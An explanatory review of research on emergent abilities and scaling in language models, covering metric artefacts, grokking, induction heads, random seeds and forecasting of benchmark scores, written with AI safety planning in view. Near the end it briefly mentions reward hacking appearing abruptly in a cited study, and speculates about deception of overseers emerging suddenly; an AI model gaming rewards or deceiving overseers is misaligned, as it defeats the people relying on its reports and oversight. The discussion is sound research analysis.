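GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this account reasonably well. If the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law in parameters, the scores of 8% and 80% imply an exponent of about 0.93. Extending that curve down to 6 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about half a percent, which agrees with the reported figure of under 1%. This is a weak test, because two of the three points were used to fit the curve. The exponent is also much larger than the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for average loss. Doubling the parameters lowers average loss by about 5%, but it cuts the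 negative logarithm of addition accuracy almost in half. Even without the distortion from exact-match scoring, the models were improving at addition far faster than at predicting text in general.

Small test sets make the flat part of a performance curve look flatter. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1% and researchers ask it 100 questions, they have a 90% chance of recording zero correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test very few large models, so they have little evidence about the shape of the curve where it rises.

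Multiple-choice tests produce a jump in a different way. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.32 scores zero, but a slight shift in probability from the wrong option to the right one earns it full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a continuous score Z improves smoothly but the benchmark reports only the probability that Z exceeds a threshold. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumps get higher gradually, but her success rate rises sharply. If the height of her jumps varies with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres,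 she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time when she averages 90 centimetres, half the time at 100, and 98% of the time at 110.

### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four publicly accessible GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved gradually with model size. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as their account implies.

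This is good evidence that the small models already had some arithmetic ability. It cannot show that the curve is smooth throughout, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the researchers had no model in between to test.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that Srivastava and colleagues had devised to flag possible emergence. With y₁, y₂ and so on as the results of successively larger models, it is

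(highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²),

with a minus sign if the lowest result comes from a larger model than the highest. The score is large when the total gain is much bigger than the typical step. Results of 2, 12, 22, 32 and 42 give a score of 4. Results of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 42 give about 25.

At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics ever produced a high emergence score. Schaeffer and colleagues then checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, and found that over 92% of those on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. That figure is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most tasks use those two metrics anyway. They also ran a more direct test that changed only the metric. They took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to have emergent abilities under the multiple-choice rule. The jumps disappeared when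 they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual answer.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also raises a statistical worry. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so a few combinations might show a jump by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, though its own figures multiply to about 90,000. Either number is large enough to make the worry reasonable.

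Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where they knew of no reported cases. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single characters, but abruptly when they had to get several right in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump. The evidence from GPT-3 and LaMDA is needed to judge whether metrics created the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted.

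Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

### Whether anything changes abruptly

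The metric critique refutes one common argument for discontinuity. A jump in exact-match accuracy does not show that anything in the model changed abruptly, because a smooth improvement would look the same on that metric. The critique does not settle whether some abilities also appear abruptly under smooth metrics.

Whether a gain looks abrupt depends partly on how many models researchers test. If three more models fill the gap in the second example above, giving results of 2, 3, 2, 4, 12, 22, 32 and 42, the emergence score falls from about 25 to 5. Shah and colleagues make the same point about Wei and colleagues' plots, where five models spread over many orders of magnitude can make a smooth trend look broken. They cite Ruan and colleagues (2024), who re-examined the supposedly emergent tasks with data from many more models. Ruan and colleagues used each model's scores on standard benchmarks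 to build a measure of general ability, which rose smoothly with compute over five orders of magnitude. Plotted against this measure, performance on the tasks follows steep but smooth curves.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared scores at equal loss instead of equal size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model performed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

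Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics on the two exam benchmarks. They found that the probability models gave to the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that always gives each one a probability of 1/4 scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75 without reading the question. A model that gives a random option a probability of 1 averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and none did better than 0.75 before reaching the threshold. The smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier score may partly have the same cause, which casts some doubt on that result too.

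Even so, Du and colleagues did not find a jump. Scores began to climb gradually once loss fell below 2.2. The finding is more troubling because exam knowledge and mathematical problem-solving began to improve at about the same loss, whereas Shah and colleagues could tolerate sudden gains that stay within a narrow capability. If the climb had been steep, several abilities would have emerged together.

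Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, gave another example in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). On a BIG-bench task that involves transcribing text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Some metrics that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same scale as exact match. His examples show that smoothness on a few arithmetic tasks doesn't generalise to every task.

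Other researchers have since looked for abrupt changes using continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random starting values can fall into two distinct groups even under a continuous metric, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. Both studied small models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all of them. That seems right, so neither side can settle a new case without measuring it.

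### How quickly a useful ability arrives

Wei's main reply to the critics was that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the user. This reply supports the claim of fast arrival, but not the claim of discontinuity. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't undermine fast arrival, because the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered ten times as many three-digit additions correctly as the 13-billion-parameter one.

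Barak extends the point to tasks that need every step right. A model that reasons through a problem in sequence can go off track after one mistake. If a task has 100 steps and nobody corrects errors, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step the success rate is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. For someone who needs the whole task done, the model goes from useless to fairly dependable while its accuracy per step improves by less than five points.

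Shah and colleagues accept much of this, although they are defending approximate continuity. They agree that the nonlinear metric is often the one that matters for general capabilities. Their defence is empirical instead. They searched the literature on emergence for dramatic gains and found that most reported jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, and they describe two:

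- GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, where the gain came with more than a tenfold increase in training compute.
- GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking when its outcome might mislead the reader. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4 or its predecessor, but outside estimates suggest roughly a tenfold increase. The task came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse.

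These results support the view that extreme jumps are rare, and both cases involve a larger increase in compute than Shah and colleagues consider usual for a new model. But their threshold for an extreme jump is high enough to exclude GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, which most people would call a large step.

Shah and colleagues set a high bar because, they argue, severe harm requires reliable execution of complex plans. This is plausible when one mistake ruins a plan for good, but less plausible when a user can try repeatedly and check the results. With 20 independent attempts, a 6% chance of success per attempt gives a 71% chance of at least one success, and a 13% chance gives 94%. Real attempts at the same problem are not independent, so these figures are too high, but an ability can still become useful well before a single attempt is reliable. Repeated attempts can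 also make the ability's arrival more gradual, since they make weaker models partly useful.

Intermediate models would have made GPT-3's gain at addition less abrupt. The 175-billion-parameter model used about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, according to Wei and colleagues' figures. On the fitted addition curve, models with 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters would have scored about 27%, 50% and 70%. A developer who trained and tested them would have seen a rapid improvement in four manageable steps.

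### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. In the ten-token example, a researcher who knew the per-token accuracy of several small models could extend that trend and raise the result to the tenth power to predict the exact-match gain. This would show that the gain on that task was foreseeable. Wei agrees that such a forecast would be very significant, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make one. He and his colleagues had found that loss improved before accuracy did, but they still could not predict from the loss when accuracy would rise. He wrote that some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Replotting old results cannot show how often later forecasts succeeded.

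The main difficulty is choosing the smooth measure before the jump occurs. Shah and colleagues warn that researchers may find it only in hindsight, after the metric they care about has already jumped. Barak gives a reason to expect this problem with harder tasks. Researchers know how to split an addition problem into digits, but for many real tasks nobody knows the component steps until someone has solved them.

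Du and colleagues' threshold has the same limitation. Loss is predictable, so a developer who knew that exam scores start to improve at a loss of 2.2 could work out which future model would reach that loss. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it, and its value does not carry over directly to models trained on other text. They also say that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed, and a developer could not use their results to determine whether one is close.

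Researchers have misread flat results before. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and suggested training a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, when Google used roughly eight times the training compute of a smaller version. Wei cites other tasks, including one from GPT-4, on which performance worsens over several increases in model size and then suddenly improves. He doubts that any change of metric would make those curves predictable.

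Some abilities surprise people because nobody tested for them. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to almost everything GPT-3 could do. Shah and colleagues count on users to find what developers miss, and see this as an advantage of releasing systems gradually. Relying on users works well if the ability is harmless or the developer can withdraw the system in time. A better metric would not help with untested abilities, because researchers can choose a metric only for a task they have thought of.

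## How sudden learning fits inside smooth curves

Because loss is an average, it can fall smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly. Experiments that follow small models through training show that some do. They also suggest that whether and when an ability appears depends partly on chance.

### Abilities that form during training

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. These layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information to bring from it. These weights make up the head's attention pattern.

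An induction head uses attention to continue repeated text. If the word "Dursleys" has appeared in a story and the model has just processed "Durs" again, the head attends to the token that followed "Durs" last time and makes "leys" more probable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how these heads form in 34 transformers. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models of many sizes, this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 50% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th.

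Induction heads formed in the same window. The mechanism needs two heads working in sequence, so ordinary one-layer models cannot form it, and they gained little in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could support the mechanism, one-layer models gained in-context learning too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers did no removal experiments on them and had only 15 snapshots from the training of each.

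The heads and the ability appeared together, so neither could serve as an early sign of the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies a simpler setting, where the network first learned to guess between the two labels in its context instead of among all five possible labels. Its accuracy later jumped to 99.99%. Someone who examined the guesses before the jump could have seen this partial progress.

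The late improvement that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) called grokking is a clearer case of hidden progress. In *Grokking*, they trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the division table modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the other half until 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect accuracy on it only after nearly a million.

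Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. The trained network represented each number as a position on a circle and added by rotating. It did this at five frequencies, each a different spacing of the numbers around the circle.

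Nanda and colleagues then measured the loss of earlier snapshots of the network, once using only those five frequencies and once with the five removed. Both measures improved continuously before the jump in accuracy, so the circular method had been forming while performance on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, while weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, was removing the memorised answers.

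These are hidden progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump and are causally linked to it. But Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier snapshots. A measure found this way cannot warn anyone the first time an ability appears. Its value for safety depends on whether the same mechanism forms in the next model, where the measure could help.

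Grokking also depends on how researchers train the network. Power and colleagues found that it typically occurred when the network had barely enough data to generalise. With more data, accuracy on the training examples and on new ones tended to rise together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

### Many small drops that add up to a power law

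Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that connects sudden learning to smooth scaling laws. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding numbers. The theory makes three assumptions:

- A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and its loss depends on which skills it has.
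- Models learn the skills that reduce loss most first, so a larger model has the same skills as a smaller one and some rarer ones.
- The frequencies with which text calls for these skills follow a power law. The k-th most common skill is useful on a share p_k of tokens, proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose each token depends on one skill, and learning the skill lowers the loss on that token from b to a. After a model has learned the n most common skills, its average loss is

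L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens for which the model still lacks the skill. For large n, this share is nearly proportional to n^(−α), so the loss above the floor a follows a power law.

For example, let α be 1, so the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The most common skill then matters on 61% of tokens, the second on 15% and the third on 7%. Let b − a also be 1, so a missing skill adds one unit of loss on each token where it matters.

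| Skills learned | Average loss above the floor | Drop from learning the next skill | That drop as a share of the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.0014 | 5% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.00036 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 | 1% |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the loss above the floor roughly halves. In every row, the next skill lowers the loss by a full unit on the tokens that depend on it. The improvement on those tokens is sudden and complete, but it barely changes the average loss. The average loss curve also gets smoother as a model learns more, since each new skill accounts for a smaller share of the remaining loss.

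Michaud and colleagues connect skills to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with twice as many parameters then has twice as many skills, and loss falls as a power law in parameters with exponent α. For data, they assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. Rarer skills then require larger datasets, and loss falls as a power law in dataset size with exponent α/(α + 1).

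They tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three positions in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. As the researchers increased the data or widened the network, loss on a single subtask stayed high and then dropped, while average loss over all 500 fell along a smooth curve close to the predicted one. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but it is only weak evidence about language, because the researchers built the dataset to satisfy their assumptions.

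The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly available models, and tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved over several sizes. The theory can account for this if most tokens depend on several skills that models learn at different sizes. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

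Michaud and colleagues then looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. According to the theory, the size of a group should fall with its rank as a power law, with an exponent of about −1.08 given how Pythia's loss falls with model size. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with quite different scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues derived their prediction from total loss, although the theory describes loss above the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for a floor and found an exponent of 0.34, which would change the prediction to −1.34. That fits the measurement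 just as well.

The formula for data predicts lower exponents than those measured. Given Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for parameters, it predicts 0.25 for data, but they measured 0.28. Given Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, it predicts 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar error for the number of training steps and suggests a rival model, which also assumes discrete skills but has loss fall equally fast with size and with steps. Researchers still use the idea of discrete skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for instance, derives from it a law for models that train repeatedly on the same text, in which a shortage of new text limits the benefit of a larger model.

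If the theory is roughly right, a developer could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text, and use that to forecast how large a model must be to learn it. This would be difficult for an ability like deceiving an overseer, which probably draws on many skills at once.

### The same recipe with different luck

In the quantization model, every network learns skills in the same order. In practice, two networks of the same size trained on the same data can end up with different abilities, even if they differ only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and usually the order of the training examples. Developers rarely train more than one large network at each size, so they see only one of the possible outcomes.

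In one experiment for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the results split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and their accuracy mostly did too, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

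Suppose training runs produce an ability 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time at four increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 34% chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, and might conclude that the ability has a sharp threshold between the second size and the third. There is also a 12% chance that the second model succeeds and the third fails. With only one run per size, the developer cannot see that the average over many runs would rise steadily.

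The first highly successful runs in the addition experiment did seem to appear abruptly, when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trains one model per size could therefore badly overestimate how large a model must be to have an ability.

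Critics of emergent abilities attribute many jumps to the choice of metric, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous one, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and still found two groups. In another experiment, they trained networks to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds per size. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. The successful runs improved with width throughout, but they became less common before average accuracy recovered. Chance might therefore explain some cases in which larger language models do worse on a task before they do better, but checking this would require training such models hundreds of times, which would be prohibitively expensive.

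Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and retrained the models 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. Since 25% is chance level, the gap mainly reflects whether a model relearned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. Loss on the MMLU questions also split into groups, but loss on the training text did not.

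### How attention patterns explain the randomness

A paper from June 2026 offers a mechanism for these differences between runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. They gave the models four tasks:

- Copying: repeat a string of digits that appeared earlier in the text.
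- In-context repetition: complete a word that appeared earlier, such as "attention" after "atten".
- Pattern completion: give the next entry in a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: choose the right name where a sentence has mentioned both Mary and John.

An ability counted as present once the model's most probable next token was the correct one. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller ones never did. Indirect object identification was harder, and most models with around 124 million parameters lacked it. Models of the same size learned a task at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

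Just before a model acquired an ability, it assigned the correct token a very small probability, and by the next snapshot that probability had jumped. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule did not create the jump. But through most of training the snapshots are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the improvement could have been gradual within that interval.

To test what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues then imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot on the earlier one, without changing its parameters. This recovered most of the gain. The earlier model could therefore already use the relevant information, and mainly lacked the attention patterns needed to deliver it. Copying, for example, required one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy. This intervention provides stronger evidence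 than observing that the heads and the ability appear together. Like the measures for grokking, however, it requires a later snapshot that already has the ability.

The relevant patterns are sparse, meaning they pick out a few tokens from many. To find out why such patterns are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on artificial tasks with known solutions. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned which inputs determined another output bit. The task was harder when each output depended on about half the inputs, and with 32 input bits the networks learned almost no version of the task within 10,000 steps.

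In a second task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. Networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps once the rows were 512 cells long. Biasing attention towards the right cells made learning begin after about 100 steps at every length tested. The main obstacle was therefore finding where to attend.

More attention heads also improved learning on both artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably while individual runs still depend on luck. It would also mean that an architecture with a better search method could acquire abilities sooner without being larger. MLP-Mixer, a different architecture, learned the first artificial task about ten times as fast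 as a transformer, though it did worse on the second.

Their main results concern single examples. When they tried several examples of the copying task, the same model solved them at different points in training. The 16 most important heads for one example overlapped with those for another by only about 23% on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, so its score can rise fairly smoothly even if the model suddenly learns to answer each one.

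### What this means for tolerable surprises

Which abilities a training run produces depends partly on chance, so failures in small models are weak evidence about what later models will do. If an ability forms in 20% of runs at some size, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will produce it, and a developer would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing one model doesn't fully show what another will do, even if they share a training recipe and have almost the same loss.

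Sudden learning is manageable for the iteration premise if surprises are "not too general", as Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind require. Most of the jumps in these experiments easily meet that condition. For example, a model that suddenly learns to continue a numbered list has not become better at everything else. If broad competence consists of thousands of such skills, learned at different times, it should improve gradually.

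Induction heads are an exception because they improved prediction across many kinds of text, enough to leave a visible bump in the average loss curve. Olsson and colleagues note that suddenly learning an ability such as arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to that curve. But induction heads formed in the first 1–2% of training for large models, long before anyone would have used the models. Finished models of different sizes also had about the same amount of in-context learning, so a developer comparing one with the next would not have seen a jump. Induction heads therefore show that a general component can form suddenly, but not that it can form late enough to surprise someone who tests only finished models.

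Dangerous abilities may also depend on their component skills differently than average loss does. Performance on a task improves gradually if each skill contributes a little, but a task that needs all of them can remain out of reach until the model learns the last one. If the skills are learned independently, the probability of having all of them is the product of their individual probabilities, as with the tokens of an answer under exact-match scoring. A modest rise in the chance of learning each skill can therefore take the complete ability from rare to common.

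Nobody has shown that long-term planning or deception works like this. Baherwani and colleagues tested elementary tasks in models with under a billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Some harmful behaviour has appeared abruptly in other small experiments. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which adding as little as 30% more parameters could lead to reward hacking. A gain would violate DeepMind's condition if one late-forming component completed many dangerous abilities at once. The experiments so far are too small to show how likely that is.

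## Predictions made in advance and how they turned out

Developers who rely on iteration must decide which dangers to test for in the next system, and prepare safeguards, before they build it. How well they can do this depends partly on whether anyone can predict the system's abilities.

The evidence comes from backtests and advance forecasts. In a backtest, researchers fit a curve to small models and check it against a larger model that already exists. In an advance forecast, someone states a prediction before anyone knows the result. Backtests tend to make a method look better than it is, because researchers can pick the tasks and the formula after seeing which ones work well. Nearly all the published work on curve fitting consists of backtests, while the forecasts by people were mostly made in advance.

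### Average scores and single tasks

David Owen of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, ran an early backtest in "How predictable is language model benchmark performance?" (2024). He fitted S-shaped curves to benchmark scores against the logarithm of training compute, then extrapolated them to models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and by about 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

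Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted scores in two steps. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. From the small models they predicted a large model's loss L, and then converted it into an error rate, the share of questions the model gets wrong:

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

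Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. The exact-match rule from the dispute over emergence is a special case. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula gives the chance of getting at least one token wrong.

The main test used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as all the models in the fit combined. The table gives the gap between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rate.

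| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 16.80% | 15.01% | 28.96% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 8.44% | 14.39% | 5.21% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 1.92% | 16.55% | 26.06% | 81.96% |

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, a gap of 80% means the forecast was 6% or 54%. The averages were far more accurate because misses in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by about 18 points, independently of one another, their average misses by only about 4 points (18/√17). An accurate average doesn't help a developer who is worried about one particular ability.

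The near-perfect forecasts of average performance also result partly from how Gadre and colleagues set up the test. They chose the 17 tasks from a pool of 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance on them by 10 points. This leaves out abilities that small models lack, which worry safety researchers most. The forecast for RedPajama also relied heavily on a single model with 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers removed it from the fit, the error in the predicted average grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. They could forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.7% without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so predicting loss took much less compute.

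### Why one score is hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores can be erratic even if nothing sudden happens inside the model. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong answer 1.5%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a smooth trend might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

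In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, this fell to 40% of questions. It fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. To forecast accuracy, a researcher therefore has to predict the probability that models will give to the wrong answers as well as to the right one.

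In 2023 Schaeffer and two co-authors used the Brier score to make LaMDA's apparent jumps disappear, but the Brier score did not solve the problem of predicting scores in advance. Evidently, a change of metric can remove a jump without making the score easier to predict.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. They counted a task as predictable if performance plotted against a transformed loss, such as its exponential, lay close to a straight line. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to interpret, had no trend, or rose abruptly along an S-shaped curve.

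The 39% is the share of tasks whose results were "close" to a line, though it is often cited as the share of abilities that people can forecast. Lourie and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "close", so another reader of the same plots might sort some tasks differently. They classified the shapes of curves for existing models and did not test forecasts. Another formula might predict results that follow an S-shaped curve, and a task that fits a line well might stop doing so at the next model size.

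They also found that performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction as models improved in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's. The two groups had used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. A developer therefore can't assume that performance on a task will be predictable just because it was for another group.

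### Recovering the lost signal

Average loss and pass-or-fail scores both discard information, and several research groups tried in 2026 to use more of it. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the accuracy curves of 144 training runs, then used it to predict the rest of a new run from the first 20%. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, against 3.6 for conventional S-shaped curves, even though the researchers had given those curves the true future loss. The network picked the better of two runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the curves. Its ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time contained it 78% of the time.

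Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each next token in expert-written solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they used early snapshots to predict accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But their method did best on only five of the ten benchmarks, and they tested this forecast on a single training run.

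Both methods predict how a training run will end from how it began. A developer planning for the next generation has to forecast a larger model, perhaps one that can do things no smaller model can. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked on this harder problem. They gave small models part of the solution, so that even weak ones got some answers right, and measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help. Leaving out the terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, their formula is

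accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

- C is the logarithm of training compute.
- H is the amount of help.
- a, b and c are fitted constants.
- σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

C and H are added together, so a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Researchers can therefore fit the curve using small models that get a lot of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will perform without help.

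On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, unaided models scored close to zero up to about 10²² FLOPs. Given the solution with half of its words hidden, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored more than 7%. The best version of this method used models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the score of one with a thousand times as much compute, and came within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models predicted about half the true score, 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, simpler versions that needed only a written solution helped reduce the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

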